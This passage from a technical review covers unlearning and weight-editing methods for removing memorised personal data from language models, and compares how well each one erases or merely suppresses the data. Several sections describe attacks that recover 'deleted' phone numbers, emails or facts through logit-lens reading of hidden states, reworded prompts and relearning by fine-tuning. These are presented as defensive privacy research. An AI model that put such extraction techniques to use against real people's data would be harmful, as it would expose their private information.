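TULIP did best in most settings. On the 3B model, when 10 per cent of the authors were to be forgotten, LUNAR had higher forget quality but lower utility (0.76 compared with 0.88). Utility here means the average overlap with the correct answers, so it isn't comparable with TOFU's usual measure. On PISTOL, a benchmark about contracts between invented companies, TULIP tied with gradient difference on one of three models and led on the other two.

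In one example, a model trained with TULIP gave the same answer as the oracle. When asked for the name of a geology author born in Karachi on a particular date, both answered "Anaya Jehangir". The RMU model still gave the correct name, "Hina Ameen", as did the model that had learned about the author.

On the 8B model, with 5 per cent of the authors to be forgotten, rewording the questions lowered TULIP's forget quality only from 0.89 to 0.81. After 4-bit quantisation it fell to 0.30, below LUNAR's 0.45 and RMU's 0.35, though scores varied enough between runs that this ranking is uncertain. The researchers suspect that removing a single direction is too small a change to survive coarse rounding. *KUDA* (2026), which also works by changing hidden states, reports no consistent recovery of forgotten information at 8 or 4 bits, so this weakness may be specific to TULIP's loss. *TULIP* includes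 no test of relearning, so it is unclear how much of the forgetting is erasure.

### Whether one set of layers can serve a whole forget set

TULIP argues that no single layer suits every fact. With the forget loss at the same layer for all tokens, forget quality was highest near the second-to-last layer but never matched the version that chose a layer for each token. Moving the loss above or below each token's estimated boundary also made forgetting worse.

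They then applied other methods' losses at TULIP's boundaries. NPO's forget quality rose from 0.394 to 0.545 and its utility from 0.859 to 0.945. RMU's forget quality rose from 0.088 to 0.394, with almost no change in utility. Each result comes from one run. In the main experiment, the standard deviation of forget quality was 0.17 for NPO, so its gain could be chance, but only 0.04 for RMU, which makes its gain more convincing.

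However, a method can train more layers than the one where it applies its loss. A loss at layer 19 can change every layer from 0 to 19. Across a whole forget set, TULIP can therefore change every layer up to the highest boundary. Its results show that the depth of the loss should vary between tokens, but they don't rule out training one fixed set of layers.

Other evidence suggests that a fixed set of layers can work, at least for suppression. Ko and colleagues used tracing to select layers and got nearly the same ones for different groups of people. Agrawal and Huang suppressed most of the forget-set answers by training layers 0–5. The model uses all its layers to produce every answer, so changes at many depths can block it. The choice of layers then mainly affects how much other knowledge the model loses.

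Erasure is harder, because the chosen layers must include every layer that stores any of the facts. A larger or more varied forget set may therefore need more layers. FOM-UL can add them, but it stops as soon as the model no longer reproduces the forget text. If layers 5 and 24 both store Federica's number, and training layer 5 is enough to stop the model from reproducing it, the copy in layer 24 remains.

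## Locate-then-edit methods applied to private facts

Like layer-restricted fine-tuning, locate-then-edit methods start by choosing layers, but they calculate the change to the weights with a formula instead of reaching it through many small training steps. Researchers designed the best-known ones, ROME and MEMIT, to change general knowledge, such as which city the Space Needle is in. Others then adapted the idea to email addresses, phone numbers and Social Security numbers.

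### An MLP matrix as a store of keys and values

An MLP has two matrices. The first, followed by a non-linear function, turns the incoming vector into a longer vector, k. The second, W, turns k into the MLP's output, v = Wk. Meng and colleagues treat k as a key and v as the value stored under it. At the last token of "Federica Azure", k identifies her and v carries what the layer has stored about her.

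ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which they introduced alongside causal tracing, gives one key a new value in one layer:

1. Run the model on 50 short random openings, each followed by the name, and average the keys at the name's last token. Call the result k₁.
2. Use gradient descent to find an MLP output, v₁, that makes the model give the new answer but hardly changes how it completes "Federica Azure is a". No weights change in this step.
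3. Change W so that k₁ produces v₁ and other keys keep their values as far as possible.

The third step has an exact solution. Let the columns of K be the layer's other keys and the columns of V their values. If W is the best least-squares fit to these pairs, then

W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

The new matrix W′ should also fit them as well as possible, but it must satisfy W′k₁ = v₁ exactly. This condition adds a term with an unknown vector Λ:

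W′ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λ k₁ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for K Kᵀ, gives the update. The condition W′k₁ = v₁ then fixes Λ:

W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ

Λ = (v₁ − Wk₁) / (k₁ᵀ C⁻¹ k₁)

Nobody has a list of all the keys a model learned, but the formula needs only C, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose keys and values have two numbers each. The second number in a value raises the score of the digits "417", which begin the phone numbers of both Federica and another person, Chloe. The rows of W are (1, 0) and (0, 2.5), so Federica's key, (1, 1), produces the value (1, 2.5). The developer wants it to produce (1, 0).

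The layer has five other keys. Four are (1, 0), including that of a man called Ben, and the fifth is Chloe's, (0, 1). C therefore has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the calculation runs:

C⁻¹k₁ = (0.25, 1)

k₁ᵀ C⁻¹ k₁ = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25

Λ = (0, −2.5) / 1.25 = (0, −2)

The update adds −0.5 and −2 to the second row of W, which becomes (−0.5, 0.5). Federica's key now produces (1, 0), as intended. The update also changes Ben's value from (1, 0) to (1, −0.5) and Chloe's from (0, 2.5) to (0, 0.5), so the model may no longer give Chloe's number either.

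Without C in the formula, Ben's and Chloe's values would both have changed by 1.25. C moves most of the change into the direction that fewer keys use, so the values for the four common keys change less and Chloe's changes more. C gives the least protection to an unusual person whose key resembles Federica's.

For single edits to GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new answer more likely than the old one in 100 per cent of cases and 96.4 per cent of reworded prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, the model preferred the right answer 75.4 per cent of the time, down from 78.1 per cent before editing.

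### Thousands of edits with MEMIT

ROME handles one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed from it, handles a batch. If the columns of K₁ are the keys to edit and those of V₁ are their new values, the change to W is

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁) K₁ᵀ (C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where a constant multiplies the estimate of C to set how strongly the old facts resist change. This update minimises the total error on old and new facts together, so it doesn't force any new value to be exact. In the two-dimensional example, it would lower the second number in Federica's value only from 2.5 to about 1.1, but Ben's would change by less than 0.3.

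MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. In the 28-layer GPT-J, causal tracing pointed to the MLPs in layers 3–8. MEMIT first finds the hidden state the name should have after layer 8. It then edits layer 3 to close one sixth of the gap between the current state and that target, recalculates the keys, edits layer 4 to close one fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8. If every edit worked exactly, each layer would contribute an equal share.

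ROME worked well for up to 10 successive edits to GPT-J but began to deteriorate at 32. After 10,000 edits, the percentages were:

| Method | New answer preferred | Same, reworded prompt | Similar subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

Each test compares the probabilities of two answers, so ROME's scores near 50 are no better than chance. The fine-tuned model scored high on the new answers, but its text became very repetitive. MEMIT did far better, though its score on similar subjects still fell by about 10 percentage points.

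### AlphaEdit's projection

Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEdit*, add a step that protects chosen facts completely. Let the columns of K now be only the keys to protect, and let P be a projection that removes the part of any vector that lies along those keys. Then PK = 0, and replacing the update Δ with ΔP gives

(W + ΔP) K = WK

The protected keys therefore keep exactly the same values, however large Δ is. In the two-dimensional example, protecting Ben's key means that the update can't use the first direction at all. To remove the 417 from Federica's value, it must subtract 2.5 in the second direction. The table shows the second number in each person's value:

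| Person | Key | Before | ROME | With Ben's key protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federica | (1, 1) | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | (1, 0) | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Chloe | (0, 1) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Ben's value no longer changes, but Chloe's changes more than it did with ROME. If the developer protected her key too, the edit would be impossible because no direction would be left for it. Real keys have thousands of dimensions, so more directions are available, but a model also has far more facts to protect.

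Fang and colleagues report that the projection adds one line of code and improves most locate-then-edit methods by an average of 36.7 per cent on LLaMA3, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The guarantee covers only the knowledge the model keeps, so it doesn't show that the old answer is gone from the hidden states or that the model can't retrieve it by another route.

### Switching off "privacy neurons" in BERT

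In *DEPN*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to edit private data out of a language model. They fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT-base on emails from the energy company Enron, then looked for MLP neurons that helped the model predict names and phone numbers. They scored each neuron by raising its activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and adding up the gradients of the private text's probability across those steps. They then fixed the activations of the highest-scoring neurons at zero.

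Switching off 200 neurons lowered the average exposure of 20 memorised phone numbers from 15.74 to 9.78. Exposure is on a log₂ scale, so a phone number's typical rank among candidate numbers became about 60 times worse. A BERT model that had never seen the emails had an exposure of 1.58, so much of the memorisation remained. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better, rose only slightly on other Enron emails, from 3.07 to 3.11. Training with differential privacy gave a much lower exposure of 3.12, but a perplexity of 5.43.

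Most of the selected neurons were in the top three of the 12 layers (10–12 in Wu and colleagues' numbering, which starts at 1), and they became more concentrated there as training went on. The control experiment weakens this as evidence that BERT holds phone numbers near its output. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered exposure to 12.48, producing more than half of the improvement that came from switching off the selected ones. Selecting neurons worked better than choosing them at random, but much of the effect didn't depend on which neurons were switched off.

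### Rewriting every layer with Private Memorization Editing

Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025), in *Private Memorization Editing*, applied MEMIT's formula to personal data that models had memorised in pretraining. They studied GPT-J and two GPT-Neo models, all trained on the Pile, a public text collection from which they extracted 3,333 email addresses, 4,503 phone numbers and 4,550 web addresses. They counted an item as leaked if a model produced it within 100 tokens when prompted with the text that came before it.

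For each leaked item, their method, PME, finds a final hidden state that would make the model output a placeholder such as mail@domain.com. It then divides the job of producing that state among the MLPs of all the layers. Each layer's share is proportional to

(x_l · x_L) / ‖x_L‖²

where x_l is the sum of the MLP outputs from the lowest layer up to layer l, and x_L is the sum over all layers.

Ruzzetti and colleagues describe each layer's share as its contribution to the leak, but x_l is a running total across layers. If three layers supply 60, 20 and 20 per cent of the final vector, the totals are 60, 80 and 100 per cent, so the lowest layer gets the smallest share even though it contributed most. The shares distribute an edit across layers, but they don't show where the model stores the item. PME changes every layer, so it can work without that information. Ruzzetti and colleagues chose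 this design partly because Hase and colleagues had found that causal tracing was a poor guide to where to edit.

These are the numbers of items leaked when the prompt contained the preceding 200 tokens:

| Model | Items | Before | After PME | After MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Emails | 179 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Phone numbers | 34 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Web addresses | 75 | 16 | 11 |
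| GPT-J | Emails | 537 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-J | Phone numbers | 161 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-J | Web addresses | 168 | 2 | 16 |

Both methods stopped nearly all the leaks of emails and phone numbers. MEMIT edited only a limited range of layers, so an edit can suppress these leaks whether it covers some or all of a model's layers.

PME did less damage than MEMIT to the rest of the model. The researchers edited all the leaked items in GPT-J at once and repeated the attacks with prompts of 50, 100 and 200 tokens. The number of successful attacks fell from 2,179 to 5 with PME and 20 with MEMIT. Perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 3.98 to 4.07 with PME and 4.24 with MEMIT. Accuracy on the common-sense test HellaSwag stayed at 0.48 with both.

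The shorter prompts were the last part of the same 200 tokens used for editing, so they were an easy test of whether the edit carried over to other prompts. Prompts such as "the email address of John Brown is" were a better test. With these, 114 attacks succeeded before editing, none after PME, and 3 after MEMIT. All these tests used only the model's most likely output, so they show suppression but not erasure.

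### Lowering a token's rank with REVS

*REVS* (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2024) edits individual neurons without switching them off. It treats a neuron as a column of W, the second MLP matrix. When the neuron is active, the MLP adds that column to its output. Multiplying the column by the output layer's matrix shows which tokens it promotes, as the logit lens does for a hidden state.

For each secret, REVS targets only the two rarest tokens, on the reasoning that an attacker needs the whole sequence. For each target token, it then:

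1. Selects the layers whose MLP output ranks the token high.
2. Takes the most active neurons in each of those layers and picks the ones that promote the token most.
3. Lowers the token's score in each chosen neuron and converts the result back into a column of W. This conversion is only approximate, so the method repeats it until the token's rank is low enough.

In the 32-layer Llama-3-8B, the target rank within a neuron was about 105,000 out of 128,256 tokens. The method edited at most 45 neurons per layer for email addresses and 130 for Social Security numbers.

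They tested it on email and web addresses that Llama-3-8B had memorised in pretraining, and on invented Social Security numbers that they had taught the model by fine-tuning. A forgetting score of 100 means that the model never ranked both target tokens in its top 100. The retention score is the percentage of other memorised secrets that the model still reproduced exactly. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, on which the unedited models scored about 48.

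| Data | Method | Forgetting | Retention | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security numbers | MEMIT | 30.7 | 22.7 | 46.2 |
| Social Security numbers | REVS | 98.9 | 82.2 | 44.2 |
| Email addresses | MEMIT | 63.6 | 24.8 | 50.6 |
| Email addresses | REVS | 59.7 | 65.7 | 47.5 |
| Web addresses | MEMIT | 34.4 | 12.0 | 50.0 |
| Web addresses | REVS | 78.2 | 30.9 | 47.8 |

MMLU accuracy changed by less than half a point in every case. The largest loss of general ability was a 3.6-point drop on GSM8K after REVS removed Social Security numbers. Ashuach and colleagues attribute this drop to the targets being numbers. Retention is a more demanding test than either benchmark. On that test, removing 50 email addresses damaged about a third of the other addresses.

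REVS did best on the numbers added by fine-tuning and much worse on the addresses from pretraining. That fits the evidence that facts added by fine-tuning are easier to remove, though the two kinds of data also differ in format. The forgetting score is lenient, since hiding one token is enough to count as forgetting. If that token is three digits of a phone number and the attacker recovers the rest, only 1,000 possibilities remain.

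### Edits that cover one phrasing or one direction

An edit tied to a particular key works only when a prompt produces a similar key. GRACE, which Ruzzetti and colleagues compared with PME, is an extreme case because it leaves the weights unchanged and substitutes a corrected output in one layer only when a prompt matches a stored key. It cut the number of email addresses GPT-J leaked from 537 to 7 with the 200-token prompts used for the edit, but only from 476 to 386 when the prompts contained just the last 100 of those tokens.

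DEPN has a similar weakness. In one test, the phone numbers had all followed the words "Contact me at" in training. With that prompt, switching off the neurons lowered exposure from 12.52 to 9.77, which makes the typical rank almost seven times worse. With "My phone number is", exposure fell only from 13.41 to 12.96, which makes the rank about 1.4 times worse. Wu and colleagues call this robust because exposure fell for every prompt, but an attacker could avoid most of the reduction by rewording the request.

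ROME and MEMIT also edit facts in only one direction. In Meng and colleagues' example, "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. If a developer edits what the model outputs after Federica's name, the model might still output her name when someone gives it the number and asks whose it is.

### Damage that grows with the number of edits

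A company that receives deletion requests every week would have to edit the same model repeatedly. ROME fails somewhere between 10 and 32 edits, which rules it out for this purpose. DEPN worked at a somewhat larger scale. For 100 phone numbers, it lowered average exposure from 12.46 to 10.47 by switching off 500 neurons. For 1,000 numbers, it switched off 2,000 neurons, but exposure barely fell, from 8.32 to 8.03, and perplexity worsened from 3.07 to 3.81.

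REVS's combined score for forgetting and retention fell as the number of email or web addresses increased, but stayed stable for Social Security numbers in Llama-3-8B. PME worked well on several hundred items, but Ruzzetti and colleagues edited them in planned batches and say that editing a model repeatedly needs more study. MEMIT also made its 10,000 edits in a single batch. AlphaEdit addresses successive edits more directly, because each update leaves the protected keys' values unchanged.

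### Facts spread over many layers

Causal tracing suggested that no single MLP holds a whole fact. The 6.6-point recovery that made the MLPs in GPT-2 XL look important came from restoring ten neighbouring layers at once. When Meng and colleagues restored a single MLP's output, the effect was usually negligible.

ROME can still change the answer by editing one layer, because the edit only has to add a vector strong enough to outweigh what the other layers contribute, not remove it. For Federica's number, layers 4, 5 and 7 might still add the correct digits while the edited layer 6 adds a stronger vector for a different answer. The final answer would change, but the correct digits could still be detectable partway through the model.

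### Recovering "deleted" facts

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, used ROME or MEMIT to delete single facts from GPT-J, then tested whether an attacker could recover each fact within 20 guesses. They argue that people would hardly consider their phone number deleted if it were one of ten leaked candidates.

Two of the attacks use the model's hidden states. The first applies the logit lens at several layers and collects the top-ranked tokens. The second collects the tokens whose probability rises or falls most from one layer to the next, since a deleted answer often climbs the ranking in the middle layers and drops out near the end. The third attack automatically rewords the question and samples several answers, so it needs no access to the model's internals.

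The researchers tried several goals for the edit. The simplest was to make the model answer "dummy". Two others were designed to resist the first attack: "head projection" pushes the old answer out of the top-ranked tokens at chosen layers, and "maximum entropy" makes the logit lens's predictions at those layers as uncertain as possible. The table gives the percentage of 587 general facts that each attack recovered:

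| Method | Goal of the edit | Logit lens | Change between layers | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Answer "dummy" | 36.8 | 37.7 | 29.0 |
| ROME | Make the old answer unlikely | 22.2 | 25.4 | 22.8 |
| ROME | Give a false answer | 99.2 | 99.8 | 20.1 |
| ROME | Head projection | 4.4 | 20.3 | 27.8 |
| ROME | Maximum entropy | 1.7 | 2.4 | 27.9 |
| ROME | Include reworded prompts | 56.4 | 60.7 | 29.3 |
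| MEMIT | Answer "dummy" | 67.1 | 72.6 | 49.3 |
| MEMIT | Maximum entropy | 34.2 | 39.0 | 50.8 |

On a second set of facts, the logit lens recovered 89 per cent of the answers after MEMIT had edited the model to output "dummy". Even with a single guess, an attacker could recover 18 per cent of the answers in the first set after ROME.

Maximum entropy was the best defence against attacks on the hidden states, at least with ROME, but it had no effect on attacks that reworded the prompt. Adding reworded prompts to the edit didn't help either, unless the attacker used exactly the same rewordings. A more aggressive edit made the rewording attack less successful, but it cut accuracy on closely related facts by 27.8 points. Patil and colleagues suggest that spreading an edit over several layers might make it easier to attack, which would explain MEMIT's worse results. They also note that MEMIT's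 edits changed the model less, and that alone could explain the difference.

Some of the recovered answers may have been lucky guesses. The answers were single common words such as "Spain", and a list of 20 likely countries will often contain the right one even if the model never learned the fact. Guessing is much less likely to recover a random phone number. Still, the near-total recovery after false-answer edits is worrying for PME, which also replaces the private item with something else and has not been tested against these attacks. But that result varied with the data. On the second set of facts, the logit lens recovered only 21 per cent of answers after the same kind of edit with ROME.

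### Later results on the same kind of attack

Ashuach and colleagues repeated the attacks on private data and made them stricter. Their attacker checks every layer and takes the 100 highest-ranked and 100 lowest-ranked tokens from each. These are the resistance scores against the logit lens, where 0 means that the attacker always finds the target tokens at the top of the ranking and 100 means that at least one target token always escapes:

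| Model | Data | MEMIT | Head projection | Maximum entropy | REVS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Social Security numbers | 30.7 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 98.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | Email addresses | 63.6 | 64.3 | 69.8 | 59.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Web addresses | 34.4 | 26.3 | 32.9 | 78.2 |
| GPT-J | Social Security numbers | 97.5 | 80.2 | 32.9 | 99.1 |
| GPT-J | Email addresses | 79.6 | 82.6 | 35.0 | 81.1 |

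REVS performed much better than the older defences on Social Security numbers and web addresses in Llama-3-8B. For email addresses, the older defences did about as well or slightly better. In Llama-3-8B, however, they also erased most of the other memorised addresses, with retention scores of about 20, compared with 66 for REVS. In GPT-J, head projection kept 76 per cent of the other addresses and REVS kept 69 per cent, so REVS had no clear advantage on email addresses in that model.

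REVS was also more robust to rewording than ROME had been. When Ashuach and colleagues asked for the Social Security numbers with prompts they had not used in the edit, the forgetting score was 89.7 in Llama-3-8B and 80.2 in GPT-J. Their version of the attack based on changes between layers is less informative, because the unedited models already scored between 84 and 97 against it.

For Llama-3-8B, the resistance scores nearly match the forgetting scores, so the logit lens found almost nothing that the final output didn't already reveal. For GPT-J, however, after REVS had removed the email addresses, the forgetting score at the output was 97.2 but the resistance score across all layers was only 81.1, so some addresses were still easier to find at intermediate layers than at the output.

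REVS chooses and edits neurons with the same output matrix that the logit lens uses to read hidden states, so it is best suited to resisting logit-lens attacks. The trained probes that Reisizadeh and colleagues used can learn to read other formats and would be a harder test. Ashuach and colleagues list probing for leftover information as future work.

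## Whether finding the right layers makes removal work better

Researchers who locate a fact before removing it expect that locating it more accurately will make removal work better. Several groups have tested this by comparing edits where a fact was located with edits elsewhere, or by writing facts into weights they chose in advance. Their results differ, partly because most groups measured only whether the model stopped giving an answer, while one also tried to recover the answers.

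### Predicting which edits will work

Hase and colleagues took the 652 facts they had traced in GPT-J and used ROME to edit each one at nine different layers, from the first to the last of 28. If tracing shows where to edit, a fact with a strong trace at a given layer should be easier to change there than a fact with a weak one. For each fact and layer, they calculated:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_clean − p_noisy)

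edit score = (q_after − q_before) / (1 − q_before)

Here p is the probability of the right answer in each of the three tracing runs, and q is the probability of the false answer that the edit should produce. One edit changed the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid to Sweden. If the probability of "Sweden" rose from 0.02 to 0.95, the edit score would be 0.93/0.98, or about 0.95.

ROME normally edits the sixth layer of GPT-J. At that layer, the correlation between the strength of a fact's trace and how well the edit worked was −0.13, so facts with stronger traces there were, if anything, slightly harder to edit. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

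They then fitted a regression to the results from all the layers:

edit score = a_l + b_l × tracing effect + error

The baseline a_l is the same for every fact edited at layer l, and b_l measures how much the tracing effect matters at that layer. R² is the share of the variation in edit scores that the regression explains. With only the baselines, which depend only on the layer number, R² was 0.947. Adding the tracing effect raised it to 0.948. The tracing effect alone gave an R² of 0.016.

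This result is less striking than it looks because ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation therefore probably came from failures at the last layer, which left little for tracing to explain. Their other experiments, which are more informative, covered three more editing methods (MEMIT, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five) and four more goals, including "fact erasure", which lowers the probability of the right answer as unlearning does. Across all the combinations, the layer number explained an average of 58.5 per cent of the variation. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points.

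The one partial exception was "fact forcing", which trains the model to give the right answer even when noise has corrupted the subject's name, as it is in causal tracing. With fine-tuning, the tracing effect explained about 3 more percentage points of the variation, compared with 1.5 in the other experiments, and this is very unlikely to be due to chance. But fact forcing has little practical use, and even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by causal tracing.

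The layer therefore matters, but tracing an individual fact doesn't help choose it. Hase and colleagues offer a hypothesis: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." But an edit score measures only suppression, so the study doesn't show whether tracing would help with erasure. It also covers only short English prompts, models of up to 6 billion parameters, and two ways of locating facts. The lookup MLPs that Guo and colleagues found by other means did better than random MLPs.

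### Whether localisation methods find the right neurons

Tracing might fail to predict how well edits work because it points to the wrong place. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) tested five other localisation methods on facts whose location they knew. They used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they fine-tuned a separate copy of a model until it memorised the sentence, changing only a small random set of MLP neurons. They then measured what share of those neurons each method found.

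A second test used passages that the models had memorised in pretraining. The researchers switched off the neurons that a method had selected for one passage and checked whether the model forgot that passage but could still recite others. The two tests ranked the five methods in the same order. The best was Hard Concrete, which the researchers adapted from pruning, a technique for making models smaller. When they used it to choose 0.5 per cent of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B and switched those off, the model forgot an average of 57.7 per cent of the tokens in the target passage.

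So localisation methods do find neurons that matter. But all five struggled to erase one passage without damaging other memorised passages, which suggests that the same neurons help the model recite several texts. If personal data works the same way, switching off the neurons behind Federica's number could also damage the model's memory of other people's numbers. The methods had to select the same percentage of neurons in every layer, so neither test shows which layers are most important.

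### The true location against a random one

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether even a perfect localisation method would help unlearning. They tried to make Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B forget 10 per cent of TOFU's questions about invented authors. They defined locations as sets of value vectors, the stored vectors that an MLP combines.

Before testing a perfect method, the researchers compared three existing ones. Each method ranked the value vectors by relevance to the forget set, and they trained the top 10 per cent with NPO. As a control, they trained a random 10 per cent.

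The researchers used two measures designed to compare runs fairly. One is based on extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete without help. If the model needs the first two tokens of a ten-token answer to finish correctly, the extraction strength is 0.8. The researchers tracked it for the forget and retain sets throughout training and combined the two into a trade-off score, where higher is better. The other measure is TOFU's forget quality at the point where model utility has dropped to 95 per cent of its original value. It is given here as a logarithm, so numbers closer to zero are better.

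| Vectors trained | Llama: trade-off | Llama: forget quality | OLMo: trade-off | OLMo: forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random selection did best in every column, though its lead over WAGLE in the first column is no larger than the variation between random runs. The comparison may also disadvantage WAGLE and MemFlex, because Lee and colleagues had to adapt both to rank value vectors, whereas WAGLE normally selects individual weights and MemFlex selects LoRA modules.

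The main experiment removed this problem by fixing the location in advance:

1. They trained an ideal copy of the model on the retained authors only.
2. They chose 10 per cent of the value vectors at random and trained only those on the authors to be forgotten. Anything the model learned about these authors therefore came from changes to those vectors.
3. They then tried to make the model forget the authors by training either the same vectors or a different random 10 per cent.

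Four unlearning losses, two models and two measures gave 16 comparisons. Averaged over five runs, the true location did better in nine comparisons and the random location in seven. None of the differences was statistically significant (the lowest p-value was 0.31). Five runs might not reveal a modest advantage, but an advantage large enough to matter in practice should have favored the true location more consistently. None of the models came close to the ideal copy. The best average forget quality was −8.56, which corresponds to a p-value below 0.001.

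Perhaps the true location didn't help because an ordinary loss measures only the model's final answer and gives little guidance about how each vector should change. To test this, the researchers trained the chosen vectors to make the MLP outputs at every layer match those of the ideal copy. The random vectors still did about as well as the true ones.

### How other weights can cancel a fact

A small invented example shows how training the wrong weights can work. Suppose that learning Federica's number added a vector d to the value vector v₁ and changed nothing else. When someone asks for her number, the MLP combines v₁ and another value vector, v₂, with coefficients of 2 and 1, so its output contains an extra 2d. A developer could subtract d from v₁, which removes the change at its source. But subtracting 2d from v₂ has the same effect on this prompt:

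2 × (v₁ + d) + 1 × (v₂ − 2d) = 2v₁ + v₂

In the second case, v₁ still contains d. If a reworded question gives coefficients of 2 and 0.5, the output contains 2d − d = d, so half of the original signal returns. Later training that changes v₂ could bring back more. The scores that Lee and colleagues used depend on the model's outputs, so they can't reliably distinguish a removed fact from one that other weights cancel.

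*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that the difference matters. The researchers found vectors in the weights of two open models that encode particular concepts, and built a benchmark from hundreds of them. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly kept the model from using them. Destroying the vectors directly removed the knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial prompts. However, these vectors encoded general concepts, and a random phone number may not have one.

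### LACUNA

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted personal data in known weights, then tried to recover it after unlearning. They used 1,200 invented people from a synthetic dataset that scatters personal details through articles, forum posts, reviews and similar texts. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own 5 per cent of the model's weights, picked individually at random.

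The models were OLMo-2 1B, which has 16 layers, and OLMo-3 7B, which has 32. The researchers continued pretraining them on a mixture of ordinary text, texts about the invented people, and questions and answers about them. When a text concerned someone in a particular group, they updated only that group's share of the weights. They updated all the weights when training on ordinary text. Finally, they trained LoRA adapters in the last two layers to teach the models the question format.

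Neither model memorised enough to be useful when each group had only 1 or 2 per cent of the weights. How the weights were arranged mattered less than how many there were, since whole attention heads and MLP neurons held about as much as the same number of scattered weights. This fits Mireshghallah and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 could memorise new text in whichever block they trained.

The unlearning tests cover email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. For each type, the forget set contains 100 people and the retain set contains another 100. The details to forget are always in different weights from the details to keep.

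The researchers measured localisation precision by giving every weight a score for how much unlearning had changed it. Precision is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the right location has a higher score than one from elsewhere. Suppose two weights in the right location changed by 0.05 and 0.02, and two weights elsewhere changed by 0.03 and 0.01. The weight from the right location changed more in three of the four possible pairs, so the precision is 0.75. Chance level is 0.5. The researchers tried several ways of scoring the changes, including whether unlearning had reversed the original update, and reported the highest precision for each unlearning method.

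They tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit edited the MLPs in layers 4–8 of both models. MemFlex used gradients to find modules where the forget and retain sets differed. SimNPO trained the whole model. It is a version of NPO that adjusts for answer length and doesn't use the original model's predictions for comparison. They also built an "oracle", which applied gradient difference only to the weights that held the data to be forgotten.

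For email addresses in the 1B model, SimNPO had a precision of 0.515 and the oracle 0.915. The oracle scores high by design because it never changes weights outside the right location. The table gives results for the 7B model. The middle columns show the percentage of tokens in the forgotten details that the model still predicted correctly, and the last column shows the range of changes in MMLU accuracy, in percentage points, across the four types of data.

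| Method | Precision | Email | Phone | Birth city | Licence | MMLU change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37.1 | 29.5 | 46.5 | 14.3 | +0.1 to +0.4 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.6 | 9.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.5 to +0.6 |
| SimNPO | 0.512–0.516 | 9.8 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 0.6 | −30.8 to −25.1 |
| Oracle | 0.910–0.911 | 1.6 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −1.5 to +0.7 |

A method can suppress personal data without specifically changing the right weights. MemFlex left almost the same amount of each detail as the oracle did, even though its precision was exactly 0.5.

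### Which details came back

The researchers then fine-tuned each unlearned model on other people's personal details that it had memorised but that were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. They asked the model for each forgotten detail 200 times and counted a person as exposed if it answered correctly at least once.

For email addresses, much of the forget set came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, less after SimNPO, and least after the oracle. Boglioni and colleagues take this as a sign that precise unlearning erases facts, while imprecise unlearning tends only to hide them.

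The results for the numerical fields support this less well. For phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did, even though its precision was barely above chance. For licences, the same people's details came back after both methods. After MemFlex, the 7B model leaked no phone numbers, which the researchers describe as an isolated exception. Numerical fields are a better test of erasure than email addresses, because fine-tuning on other people's addresses could help a model guess some of the forgotten ones.

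SimNPO lowered the 7B model's MMLU accuracy by at least 25 points, so some of the personal data may have failed to return because the whole model was damaged. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* found the same pattern in Yi-6B, where only the most destructive unlearning prevented recovery.

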